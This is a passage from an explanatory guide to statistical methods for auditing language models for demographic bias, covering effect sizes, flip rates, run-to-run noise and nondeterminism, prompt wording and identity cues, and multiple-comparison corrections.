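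*Belief-Sim* (2026) cautions that a low flip rate does not prove fairness either. If all the flips in that 2.2% went against one group, the gap would be 2.2 percentage points. The flip rate also misses shifts in the model's probabilities that are too small to change its decision. In the audit by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, one commercial model declined to choose a person in 99.5% of ambiguous questions, but its underlying probabilities still leaned towards the stereotype.

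### Cohen's cut-offs

The best-known labels for effect sizes come from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, whose *A Power Primer* (1992) gives 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large for both d and h. He meant a medium effect to be visible to the naked eye of a careful observer, a small effect to be noticeably smaller than medium but not trivial, and a large effect to be as far above medium as small is below it.

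Cohen wanted to help researchers choose a sample size when they had no idea how large an effect to expect, and he acknowledged that his definitions "were made subjectively". Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, point out that he recommended them only when researchers had no better basis, and that he later told friends he regretted suggesting them at all.

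For selection rates, the cut-offs are surprisingly permissive. Cohen lists pairs of proportions that give an h of about 0.2, the value for a small effect. The gaps and impact ratios follow from his pairs:

| Selection rates | Gap (points) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 5 | 0.50 |
| 20% and 29% | 9 | 0.69 |
| 40% and 50% | 10 | 0.80 |
| 60% and 70% | 10 | 0.86 |
| 80% and 87% | 7 | 0.92 |
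| 90% and 95% | 5 | 0.95 |

An auditor who ignores everything below 0.2 would therefore ignore a gap of nine points between two groups with selection rates near 50%. If one group's selection rate is 1%, the other's would have to reach about 4% for the difference to count as even small. Both models at the start of this section have disparities far below 0.2, even though one of them halves a group's chances.

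The labels also conflict with one another. *Effect Sizes*, a table of rules of thumb from the Center for Evidence-Based Management, puts a small odds ratio at 1.5 and a medium one at 2.5. By that standard, the odds ratio of 2.02 for rates of 2% and 1% is between small and medium. But the d for the same decisions is 0.08, less than half the value for a small effect.

### Benchmarks from published research

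Funder and Ozer argue that calling an effect "small" is meaningless without saying what it is small compared to, or for what purpose. They first suggest comparing an effect with others that people already understand. They use the correlation r, which runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. They call 0.05 very small, 0.10 small, 0.20 medium and 0.30 large, and they suspect that most psychological results of 0.40 or more are gross overestimates. Cohen's values for small, medium and large were 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50.

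These lower benchmarks fit what researchers typically find. Funder and Ozer cite a review of 708 correlations from meta-analyses in social and personality psychology, in which the average was 0.19 and only a quarter exceeded 0.29. *Correlational Effect Size Benchmarks* extracted 147,328 correlations from two journals of applied and personnel psychology, the field that studies hiring. When it sorted the correlations by size into three equal groups, the boundaries were about a third to a half of Cohen's values.

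Even the lower benchmarks are too permissive for an audit. When two groups are the same size and their selection rates are centred on 50%, r is the gap in percentage points divided by 100, so "very small" corresponds to a five-point gap and "small" to a ten-point gap. More fundamentally, an average correlation in psychology reflects how strongly traits, situations and behaviour are related, which is no standard for how much an applicant's name should affect a hiring decision. The acceptable effect of a name is presumably close to zero. The audit itself would provide a better benchmark. If an extra year of relevant experience raises the model's selection rate by four points, then a two-point gap between groups is equivalent to half a year of experience.

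The second remedy is to work out the consequences. One of Funder and Ozer's examples is a correlation of 0.03 between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack, which corresponded to 85 fewer attacks in a sample of 10,845 people. They particularly dislike squaring a correlation to get the percentage of variance explained. In a game where one coin toss decides whether a player wins a nickel and another decides whether they win a dime, the dime explains 80% of the variance in winnings and the nickel 20%, although a dime is worth only twice as much. By the same arithmetic, group identity explains about 0.04% of the variance in decisions when a model selects 52% of one group and 50% of another, and about 0.17% when it selects 2% and 1%. An auditor could easily use either figure to make a disparity seem negligible.

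Not every small effect is important. Primbs and colleagues (2022) warn that general arguments in favour of small effects could be used to justify all of them, and they recommend judging effects in relative terms. Funder and Ozer also accept that some effects add up over repeated occasions while others fade or reverse. They reject the common complaint that large samples make unimportant effects statistically significant, because a large sample also gives a more accurate estimate of how small the effect is. This answers the complaint only if researchers report the effect size in a form that readers can interpret.

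### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

The largest audit so far, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), relies heavily on Cohen's d. It tested how 16 openly available models treat 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies. It used 12 tasks, four for each type of entity, such as judging a country's credibility or a company's financial risk.

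For each task, the team had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences with a placeholder for the name, each with enough information to determine the answer. One described a country whose funding claims collapsed when its partners asked for verification, so the right label was "Not Credible" whether the country was Sweden or Algeria. The team inserted every name into every sentence for the relevant tasks, in three languages (English, Russian and Chinese) and with four versions of the prompt. Across 16 models, that makes 192 combinations of language, prompt and model, which brings the total to about 1.9 billion.

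The models ran at temperature 0, but the team recorded the probability of every label and not just the top one. They gave the labels weights from worst to best and calculated the expected score for each name in each sentence. They then normalised it:

normalised score = (score for this name − average for all names in this sentence) / standard deviation across names in this sentence

A score of 0.5 means the model rated a name half a standard deviation more favourably than the average name in the same sentence. Donald Trump averaged −0.87 and Jacinda Ardern +0.55, while North Korea averaged −1.26 and Sweden +0.62. To check that invented sentences could reasonably stand in for real ones, the team repeated the exercise with news articles, tweets and fact-checked statements. For the models they list, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and most were above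 0.8.

To avoid pseudoreplication, Elbouanani and colleagues averaged the scores for each entity before testing, so a comparison of politicians uses at most 984 averaged scores. They also calculated d for every significant difference and classed values below 0.2 as negligible, to report only disparities that were both statistically robust and large enough to matter.

Politicians from the left and centre averaged 0.040, and those from the right and far right averaged −0.052 (d = 0.96). Women scored higher than men (0.075 against −0.019, d = 0.99), and Western industrialised countries scored higher than the Global South (0.277 against −0.053, d = 1.94). The direction of these differences was mostly the same across models, languages and prompts.

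Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that some of the associations with public entities measured in their audit may reflect knowledge of the world rather than unfairness. Most names made little difference to how often the models chose the right label. On the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the best-performing entities were less than 0.01 above average. North Korea was 0.10 below average, which is a much clearer sign of a practical problem than a normalised score of −1.26.

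### Why the same gap can be negligible or large

The difference between left-leaning and right-leaning politicians has a d of 0.96, which is large by Cohen's standard. But their average normalised scores differ by only 0.092. The unit of that score is the standard deviation between names in a single sentence, so the difference is about 0.09 standard deviations, which is negligible under the audit's own rule.

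The two figures divide the same gap by different standard deviations. For a single sentence, the standard deviation across politicians is 1 by construction. Each politician's overall average combines nearly 800,000 answers, so most of the variation from sentence to sentence cancels out and the averages lie very close together. Their standard deviation is only about 0.096 (0.092 divided by 0.96).

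A simplified formula shows how this depends on the number of answers:

d = gap / √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/m)

Here m is the number of answers in each politician's average, and ρ is the share of the variance due to stable differences between politicians in the same group. The reported figures imply a ρ of about 0.0092. If the remaining variation is independent from one answer to the next, d grows as follows:

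| Answers averaged per politician | Cohen's d for a gap of 0.092 | Cohen's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | below small |
| 10 | 0.28 | small |
| 100 | 0.67 | medium |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | large |
| Unlimited | 0.96 | large |

Statisticians often recommend d because, unlike a p-value, it doesn't systematically change as the sample grows. This holds when an auditor adds more politicians, but d does grow when the auditor adds more answers for each politician and averages them, which is how audits of language models usually become very large. Zhu and colleagues also warn that the number of test items grouped into one unit changes the standard deviation and therefore the effect size.

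Both values of d are correct, but one compares politicians' overall averages and the other compares their scores in single sentences. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve and one politician is picked at random from each side, the left-leaning politician would have the higher average about 75% of the time, but the higher score in a single sentence only about 53% of the time. The first figure matters to a researcher who wants to know whether models have a consistent political lean, while the second is closer to what matters to someone using a model to classify one article.

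Even the smaller figure doesn't show how often the label would change, because the normalisation removed the original units. If all the names in a sentence produce almost identical probabilities, the standard deviation is tiny, and a shift of 0.092 standard deviations barely changes the probability. Averaging can also make very small gaps count as findings. On the leadership task, far-right politicians scored 0.017 and others −0.003. That gap of 0.02 standard deviations has a reported d of 0.33, above the audit's threshold.

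### Paired comparisons use another denominator

When Elbouanani and colleagues compared the same entities under two conditions, such as two kinds of prompt, they divided by the standard deviation of the differences. This version is called d_z. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes it as a signal-to-noise measure, because it compares the average change with the variability of the changes. If both conditions have the same standard deviation, it is related to the ordinary d by:

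d_z = d / √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between the paired scores. As *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* notes, d_z is larger than the ordinary versions when r is above 0.5 and smaller when r is below 0.5. It also reports an objection by Dunlap and colleagues that the correlation makes an effect more noticeable without making it any bigger.

Counterfactual pairs share a résumé, so the correlation r between their ratings is usually very high. Suppose a model rates résumés from 1 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average gap between names is 0.1 points, and the paired ratings correlate at 0.98. The ordinary d is 0.05, but the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.4, so d_z is 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.2, the gap would count as negligible by d but not by d_z.

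The entity audit applies one set of cut-offs to both versions, but inconsistently. It presents two effects as findings even though both are negligible under its own rule: newer Qwen models are slightly more biased than older ones (d = 0.054), and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduces bias (d = 0.086). Yet it describes the larger overall effect of changing the prompt (d = 0.140 and 0.184) as minimal.

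The d of 0.086 may be an error, because it equals the difference between the averages for the two kinds of model (0.432 and 0.346) before dividing by the standard deviation. Another passage gives the same averages with a d of 0.434, but describes the effect as a reduction in variation between languages. If 0.434 is correct, the effect of instruction tuning passes the audit's threshold after all. Readers could have checked which value is right if the audit had printed the standard deviation next to each d.

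### Requiring both significance and size

Other auditors formally require a minimum effect size. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (Bosnjakovic, 2026) compared 18 models from six developers on 18 traits, such as how readily a model defers to authority. The models filled in blanks in short passages, and each answer received a score from 1 to 5. A difference between two developers counted as meaningful only if its p-value was below 0.05 after correction for the number of comparisons and its d was at least 0.2.

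Bosnjakovic gives two reasons. Each developer's models gave several hundred answers per trait, enough for a difference of a tenth of a point on the five-point scale to be statistically significant. Those answers also came from only three or four models per developer, so the p-values were too low. Of 230 possible comparisons, 79 met both conditions.

The rule handles the first problem well because d is calculated here by dividing by the standard deviation of individual answers, so extra questions don't inflate it. On deference to authority, Mistral averaged 1.94 and Anthropic 1.59, with a d of 0.479. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.73 points, so a difference must be roughly 0.15 points on the five-point scale to reach the threshold of 0.2.

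The minimum-size rule does not solve the second problem, because it adds no independent evidence. On the same trait, Meta's three models averaged 2.25, 1.89 and 1.69, and Anthropic's three averaged 1.73, 1.54 and 1.51. Bosnjakovic reports a d of 0.41 for this comparison and counts it as meaningful. If d is calculated from one average per model, as in the entity audit, the same 0.35-point difference gives a d of 1.6, but an ordinary t-test on the six averages is not significant (p is about 0.12). One small Meta model accounts for much of the difference. Bosnjakovic says so, publishes the results for each model, and limits the conclusions to the models tested.

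An auditor of hiring decisions could sensibly adopt the two-part structure, but not the threshold of 0.2, under which the nine-point gap and the halved chances described earlier would count as too small to matter. The auditor should base the minimum size on the consequences of the decision and state it in the decision's own units.

### What a report must state

For yes-or-no decisions, the essential figures are the two selection rates. Readers can use them to calculate the gap, both ratios, the odds ratio and h, but can't recover the rates from any one of those measures. For scores, the equivalent figures are each group's average and the range of the scale. Either way, the report should include a confidence interval that accounts for repeated use of the same names and documents.

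If the report includes a d, it must also give:

- the standard deviation in the denominator, as a number
- whether that is the standard deviation of single answers, of averages or of paired differences
- what each average covers (a name, an entity or a model) and how many answers went into it

Auditors should report the flip rate separately for each direction, along with the flip rate when they repeat identical requests. They should also explain any threshold for calling a gap small and give the date they chose it, so that readers can see whether the auditors had already looked at the results.

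A complete statement for the previous section's audit, which had 20 names per group and 500 résumés, might be: "The model selected 52.0% of applicants with one set of names and 50.0% with the other, a gap of 2.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 2.8, allowing for variation across names and résumés). The decision changed in 5.0% of pairs (3.5% in favour of the first group and 1.5% in favour of the second), compared with 1.8% when we repeated identical requests."

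## How much does a gap change when the model is run again or the audit is worded differently?

If an auditor runs the same audit twice, with a million answers per group and selection rates near 50%, randomness in the model's answers typically makes the two gaps differ by about 0.1 percentage points or less. Rewording the request or signalling group identity in another way can change the gap by much more.

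An audit's result can vary for three reasons even when the model and the applicants stay the same. A new seed changes the random draws. At temperature 0, where there are no random draws, small rounding differences on the server can still change an answer. The result can also depend on the auditor's choices about the wording of the request, the format of the answer and how group identity is signaled. Running more queries mostly averages out the variation from seeds and rounding, but not the effect of a design choice that every query shares.

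### New seeds

A new seed is more likely to change a yes-or-no answer when the model is closer to a tie. If the model answers Yes with probability p, two runs with different seeds will disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% when p is 0.5, 18% when it is 0.9 and 2% when it is 0.99. In an audit with many borderline résumés, many answers will change between runs, but the selection rate will change little because the changes from Yes to No and from No to Yes nearly cancel.

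*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested 10 reasoning strategies (ways of prompting a model to work through a problem) and 12 models on six tasks, with 30 runs of each combination. Shifts that affected a whole run explained only 1.2% of the variance in individual scores for strategies and 0.6% for models. The task, the system, the question, the run and the amount of text together left about a quarter of the variance unexplained. Much of that remainder probably comes from answers that change from one run to the next, so a model's scores on single questions can vary widely while its average barely moves. Even small shifts in the average matter when two results are close. On one question-answering task, the better of two strategies scored higher in only 77% of paired runs.

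### Why answers vary at temperature 0

When Potamitis and colleagues set the temperature to 0 for some of these tests, scores varied about as much between runs as they did at 0.7. This is surprising because the random seed doesn't affect sampling at temperature 0.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, the result is 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, the result is 0.1.

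A server processes requests from many users in batches, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on the batch size. Batch size varies with how many people are using the service, so the same request can produce slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, a different one may score highest, and the rest of the answer may then diverge because the model builds on what it has already written. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) adds other causes, such as reusing stored calculations and, in some models, sending each token through only some of the components. It also reports that answers from OpenAI's service diverged at a few token positions even with a fixed seed.

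Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects a small Qwen model. They ran the same texts alone and in a batch of 32, and found that the model's preferred next token changed at 62 of 32,640 points, or 0.19%. At all 62, the scores of the top two tokens were less than 0.05 apart, which would mean probabilities of about 51% and 49% if no other token were possible. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. In a separate comparison of number formats, they counted 45 changes with a common 16-bit format, 320 with a coarser one and none with a 32-bit format.

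A yes-or-no answer may need only one token, but a long answer needs hundreds, so it has more chances to change. If each token has a 0.19% chance of changing, about 17% of 100-token answers will change somewhere. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of a small model's worked answers differed in at least one token between the two conditions. Some tests miss the problem. One model's results were identical at every batch size tested when texts were 512 tokens long, but with 384-token texts, batches of 8 or 16 altered more than half of the differences between the top two scores.

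Auditors who run a model on their own hardware can use software that keeps the order of additions fixed, though this can halve the speed at which the model runs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that SGLang, a program for running models, produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials with its normal settings and only one with its deterministic settings. Users of a hosted service usually can't choose such settings, and Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed doesn't control which version of the model the service is running.

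There is no obvious reason why rounding would favour one group, but the timing of requests can create a difference between groups. If the auditor sends all the requests for one group on Monday and all those for the other on Tuesday, the effect of a model update or a change in server load could look like a gap. Sending the requests in random order prevents this.

### The noise-floor comparison

The noise floor is the variation that remains when nothing relevant to group identity changes. To measure it alongside the effect of a name, an auditor needs at least four answers per résumé:

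| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claire | A | B |
| Aisha | C | D |

Suppose an audit runs the same prompt with two names, using the same two random seeds for each name. Comparing the two answers for one name measures the noise floor, which is how much answers differ when only the seed changes. This can then be compared with how much answers differ between names when the seed is the same. If the name has no effect of its own, answers for different names should differ no more than answers for the same name.

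Fixing the seed doesn't remove the randomness from the comparison between names. Changing the name shifts the model's probabilities slightly, so a draw that falls close to the boundary between two tokens can select a different token for each name, and the rest of the two answers can then differ. The auditor should therefore compare differences between names with the noise floor, not with zero.

A flip rate can be no higher than the noise floor even when there is a real gap between names. Suppose that for every résumé a model selects Claire 52% of the time and Aisha 50% of the time, a gap of two percentage points, and that each run is independent. The decision will differ between the names in 50% of pairs, which is the flip rate. It will also differ in 50% of pairs when the auditor runs Aisha's request twice, which is the noise floor.

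### Nearly a million résumé summaries

*Bias in the Tails* applied the noise-floor comparison to résumé summaries, which a recruiter or another model might read before making a decision. The team built 1,073 synthetic résumés, most in five versions with different job tasks, for a total of 5,118 versions. They paired each version with three job adverts and eight names, one name for each combination of gender and four racial or ethnic groups. Four models (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B) summarised every combination twice at temperature 0, with a different seed each time, producing 982,656 summaries. Each summary was supposed to have three factual sentences and a fourth explaining how the applicant's experience suited the job.

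The largest gap between groups in average summary length was 0.71 tokens, in summaries that averaged about 102 tokens. The largest gap in average sentiment was below 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The length gaps were statistically significant for all four models and the sentiment gaps for two, but the team judged both negligible in practice.

Two summaries for different names shared slightly fewer words than two for the same name. On a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary, the overlap was 0.02 to 0.07 lower for the three open-weight models, depending on the sentence, and at most 0.01 lower for GPT-4o-mini.

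The clearest differences were rare, large changes in the fourth sentence. The team used automatic tools to score its subjectivity and its agency, meaning how far it presents the applicant as someone who takes initiative. They counted a change as large if it exceeded 95% of the changes between seeds for the same name, so about 5% of repeats produced a large change by definition. For some groups, changing the name produced large changes in the open-weight models' scores 1.4 to 1.8 times as often as a repeat did, or roughly 7% to 9% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, changing the name had about the same effect as a repeat, but its repeats varied a lot. Even at temperature 0, its agency score changed in 72% of repeats, compared with 23% for Gemma.

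A recruiter might not notice some of these changes. In one example, Llama's summary for an Asian woman's name mentioned "the ability to direct staff", while the summary for a Black man's name listed "staff management". The agency scores were 0.08 and 0.90, respectively. The team did not ask recruiters to check the scores, but it did test whether the wording affected other models' decisions. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma rated each applicant's fit from 1 to 10 after reading the original résumé, only the fourth sentence, or the full summary. Gemma wrote the summaries for this test, which covered 5,000 sets of eight names. The flip rate is the share of name pairs in which only one applicant reached a score of 6.

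| Judge and measure | Résumé | Fourth sentence only | Full summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini: flip rate | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma: flip rate | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini: sets with scores 2 or more points apart | 5.4% | 14.0% | 5.9% |
| Gemma: sets with scores 2 or more points apart | 8.1% | 20.6% | 8.3% |

When the judges read the résumés, average scores differed slightly but consistently between groups, with Black and Hispanic women tending to score highest and white men lowest. When they read only the fourth sentence of the summary, GPT-4o-mini showed no significant differences between groups and Gemma's were negligible, yet both judges changed their decisions more often. The team calls this symmetric instability, because the name can change an applicant's result but no group gains on average. An audit that compared only selection rates would miss it. However, a recruiter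 would probably see the full summary, and decisions based on it flipped at rates much closer to those for the résumé.

Among sets in which a new name produced a large change in the fourth sentence, 72% to 88% also had a large change between seeds when the name stayed the same, depending on the model and the measure. Among all sets, only 18% to 21% did. A strong and stable effect of a name would produce large differences between names but not between seeds, and only the remaining 12% to 28% of the sets that changed with the name fit this pattern. Names therefore seem to matter mainly when the model is already close to choosing different words.

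The overlap arises partly because both measures use the same 16 summaries in each set, so one oddly worded summary can produce a large difference on both. Each set also allows 28 comparisons between names but only 8 between seeds, so there are more chances to find a large difference between names. Even so, only 22% to 29% of sets had a large difference between names.

An employer could still repeat a request with the same name to identify roughly three-quarters of the cases in which a different name might matter, then send those cases to a person for review. This requires no information about group identity.

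Two seeds are too few to classify individual cases reliably. If a phrase comes out differently one time in ten, two runs will still agree 82% of the time, making the case look stable. The team did not control for batching or stored calculations, two of the main reasons answers vary at temperature 0. Their noise floor describes the systems they used at the time, and a company running the same models at a higher temperature would probably have a higher one.

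### Wording and answer format

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in standard tests without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding typos or extra spaces. These alterations accounted for up to half of the variance in whether a model answered correctly. A single type of alteration changed the ranking of the models in 63% of cases. But the team ran each version only once, so their estimate also includes any variation that rerunning the same version would have caused.

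Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured variation between runs and between wordings separately. They asked 12 models ten survey questions about values, first with ten seeds and one wording, then with 30 wordings. For each model and question, they added the standard deviations across seeds and across wordings, and compared the total with the spread between models. The total was larger in 49 of 117 cases (42%). They acknowledge that adding standard deviations overstates the combined noise. Averaging over the 30 wordings would reduce that noise.

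Testing different seeds isn't enough to show how much a model's answers can vary. Nguyen and Ahmad ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 with deterministic settings, so its answers didn't vary at all across repeated runs. When they changed the wording, its answers to a question about homosexuality had a standard deviation of 1.23 points on a ten-point scale.

These studies measured scores and answers rather than the gap between groups that an audit measures. If a new wording raises the selection rate of both groups from 50% to 60%, the gap doesn't change. It changes only if the wording affects the groups differently. For example, a model might favour one group more when asked to find someone who will fit in with the team than when asked to assess technical skill. An auditor can check this by calculating the gap separately for each wording.

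The answer format can matter even more than the wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing tested five versions of the instructions for a multiple-choice exam. One version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the token limit cut off many responses. Messing excluded that version, and the wording then explained 2.7% of the variance in the average score. Including it and counting the incomplete responses as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%. The order in which a request lists the candidates can also affect the result.

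### Different signs of the same identity

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested whether the result of an audit depends on how it signals identity. Starting from 501 questions, they built 14,440 requests for medical, salary and legal advice, in which the right answer did not depend on the user's race or gender. They then signalled race or gender in four ways:

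- a first name, taken from one of three lists
- a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English (for race only)
- an earlier conversation between a model and a real member of the group
- an explicit statement, such as "User is a Black male"

Combining these with the requests produced 14.8 million prompts, which they sent to Llama-3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2.

For each request, the team calculated how far an identity cue moved the model's answer from its answer without one. The changes for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same. For different types of cue signalling the same group, the correlation was only about 0.66. So the answers depended more on how the prompt signalled identity than on which group it signalled. The three lists of names had few names in common but gave almost identical results, with a correlation of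 0.99.

The direction of the bias also depended on the cue. In 8 of the 9 combinations of model and task, the model appeared to favour Black users with at least one cue and white users with another, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The same was true of gender in 8 of 9 combinations. An auditor who used only one cue would have reached a different result from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender.

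Those figures don't show how large the reversals were. Each cue was tested on up to a million prompts per task, so two intervals can fall on opposite sides of equal treatment even if both gaps are tiny, and the gaps for names and conversation histories were mostly close to zero. The majority is also an imperfect standard. Names rarely disagreed with it, perhaps partly because three of the cues were lists of names.

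The cues differ in how clearly they signal race to a model. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to guess the user's race, it identified Black users 99.3% of the time from explicit statements, 8.6% to 35.6% from names, and less than 2% from earlier conversations. A cue can also change a model's answer without signalling race. OLMo2 never identified a user as Black from dialect, but dialect produced larger disparities in OLMo2 than in either of the other models, with Black-to-white outcome ratios of 1.04, 1.08 and 0.92 on the three tasks. OLMo2 may have been responding to the grammar or vocabulary of the request.

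To check whether randomness could explain the differences between cues, Tonneau and colleagues repeated a sample of the GPT-5.2 requests five times at temperature 1, for a total of 18,000 calls. They compared the variation between runs with the range of average answers across eight conditions, including one with no cue.

| Advice | Largest standard deviation between runs | Range of averages across conditions | Range ÷ standard deviation |
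|---|---|---|---|
| Medical (answers of Yes) | 1.3 points | 72.1% to 92.3% | 16 |
| Legal (answers of Yes) | 2.1 points | 27.0% to 38.3% | 5 |
| Salary | $676 | $81,700 to $93,600 | 18 |

The spread between conditions was therefore 5 to 18 times as large as the random variation. The averages of eight identical conditions would span nearly three standard deviations by chance, so the lower ratio is weaker evidence than it seems. The table also compares average answers, not gaps between groups. Even so, randomness cannot explain a difference of 20 percentage points in how often the model recommended medical care.

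Random variation between seeds can still be larger than a small gap. For OLMo2, the average ratio of outcomes for Black and white users was 1.012, which is 0.012 away from equal treatment, while the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.015.

### Where extra queries help

Messing splits the variance of an average score into parts that shrink at different rates. A simplified version is:

variance of average ≈ σ²(item) / N + σ²(wording) / V + σ²(item × wording) / NV + σ²(repeat) / NVR

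N is the number of items (such as exam questions or résumés), V is the number of wordings, and R is the number of times the auditor repeats each request. The item-by-wording term covers items that respond differently to a change of wording. Repeats reduce only the last term, which is usually small already because it is divided by N, V and R.

In a safety test where three models judged 141 responses, the choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variance, and disagreement between judges over particular responses explained another 16.7%. Wording alone explained less than 0.5%, but differences in how judges reacted to the wordings explained 12.4%. Repeats also explained less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Increasing to five wordings and eight repeats would cut it by only another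 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as the original setup.

In the multiple-choice exam, about 80% of the variance came from differences between questions. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget for new questions first and new wordings afterwards. Once there were no new questions left, adding wordings eventually halved the error compared with adding none.

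Messing also simulated comparisons between chatbots, using one judge and one wording. With 100 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence intervals worked reasonably well. With 2,000, they contained the average result across all judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result for that one judge and wording.

These percentages describe average scores, so they can't be applied directly to gaps, but the same reasoning applies. The earlier audit had 20 names per group, 500 résumés and a standard error of 0.4 points. Suppose its true gap also varies between wordings, with a standard deviation of one point.

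| Wordings | Repeats of each request | Total queries | Standard error of the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 500 | 10,000,000 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000,000 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.42 |

Running ten times as many repeats barely changes the standard error, while spreading the original million queries over ten wordings halves it. The benefit of adding wordings depends on how much the gap really varies between them, which an auditor can estimate from a small pilot. If the gap hardly varies, adding new names and résumés is a better use of the budget.

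A company that always uses the same prompt should audit that prompt. Other wordings matter only if the company might change the prompt or if users write their own. A researcher who makes a claim about the model in general needs a range of wordings and cues. Averaging the cues may hide a reversal, so Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting each cue's result separately, along with the range.

### How many seeds to run

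Running every request twice is enough to measure the average noise floor in a large audit, because thousands of requests each provide a comparison. But two runs are too few to measure shifts that affect a whole run, such as those caused by a model update, or to tell whether an individual case is stable. The table shows how more runs help with both problems. Its middle column assumes that the gaps from different runs follow a bell curve.

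| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation between runs, if the measured value is 0.10 points | Chance that an answer that changes one time in ten looks stable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 to 3.2 | 82% |
| 3 | 0.05 to 0.63 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.06 to 0.29 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.07 to 0.18 | 35% |
| 30 | 0.08 to 0.13 | 4% |

Potatmitis and colleagues calculated that they needed at least nine runs to detect the variation that concerned them, and chose 30 to be safe. For a large bias audit, a sensible plan is to run everything twice, a representative sample ten times over several days, and individual cases whose stability matters 30 times. If the model doesn't accept a seed, the auditor can send the same request again.

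Using one fixed seed throughout makes a result easier to reproduce, but it does not replace repeated runs. Auditors should decide how many seeds to use before they see any results, and report the results from every seed.

An audit report should state the temperature, the number of runs, their dates, the model version and whether the auditor could set the seed. It should give the average gap and its standard deviation across runs. If the audit used several wordings or cues, the report should list the gap for each one, including any in the opposite direction.

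## What happens when hundreds of groups, tasks and models are compared?

An audit of eight groups has 28 pairs of groups to compare. If the auditor repeats these comparisons for 12 tasks and 16 models, there are 28 × 12 × 16 = 5,376 comparisons. If every model treated every group identically, about 269 of them would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

The comparisons overlap, so one unlucky draw for one group affects all seven of its comparisons. The average number of false findings is still 269, but they tend to cluster, so one audit may have far fewer and another far more. Seven significant gaps that all involve the same group may result from a single unlucky draw.

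Much smaller audits also run hundreds of tests. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how 11 models rated the urgency of emergency calls from 1 to 5. It used 15 pairs of transcripts that differed only in a sign of religion, gender or race, and each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin. The 19,800 answers were used for 330 tests, one for each combination of model, scenario and language. If none of the signs had any effect, about 16 or 17 of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance.

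### Three corrections, worked through

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests, a p-value must be below 0.05 / 8 = 0.00625.

Holm's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 / 8, the next with 0.05 / 7, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and rejects no further hypotheses.

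The Benjamini–Hochberg method uses the same sorted list but compares the p-value at rank k with k × 0.05 / 8. The auditor finds the last p-value on the list that meets its threshold, then counts it and every p-value before it as significant.

Suppose an auditor compares two groups in eight occupations:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
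| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.00625 | 0.00714 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.00625 | 0.00833 | 0.01875 |
| 4 | 0.027 | 0.00625 | 0.01000 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.01667 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.200 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.700 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |

Without correction, six occupations have a significant gap. Bonferroni leaves one and Holm leaves two. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves five, because the fifth-smallest p-value is below its threshold. The fourth-smallest counts too, although it is slightly above its own threshold.

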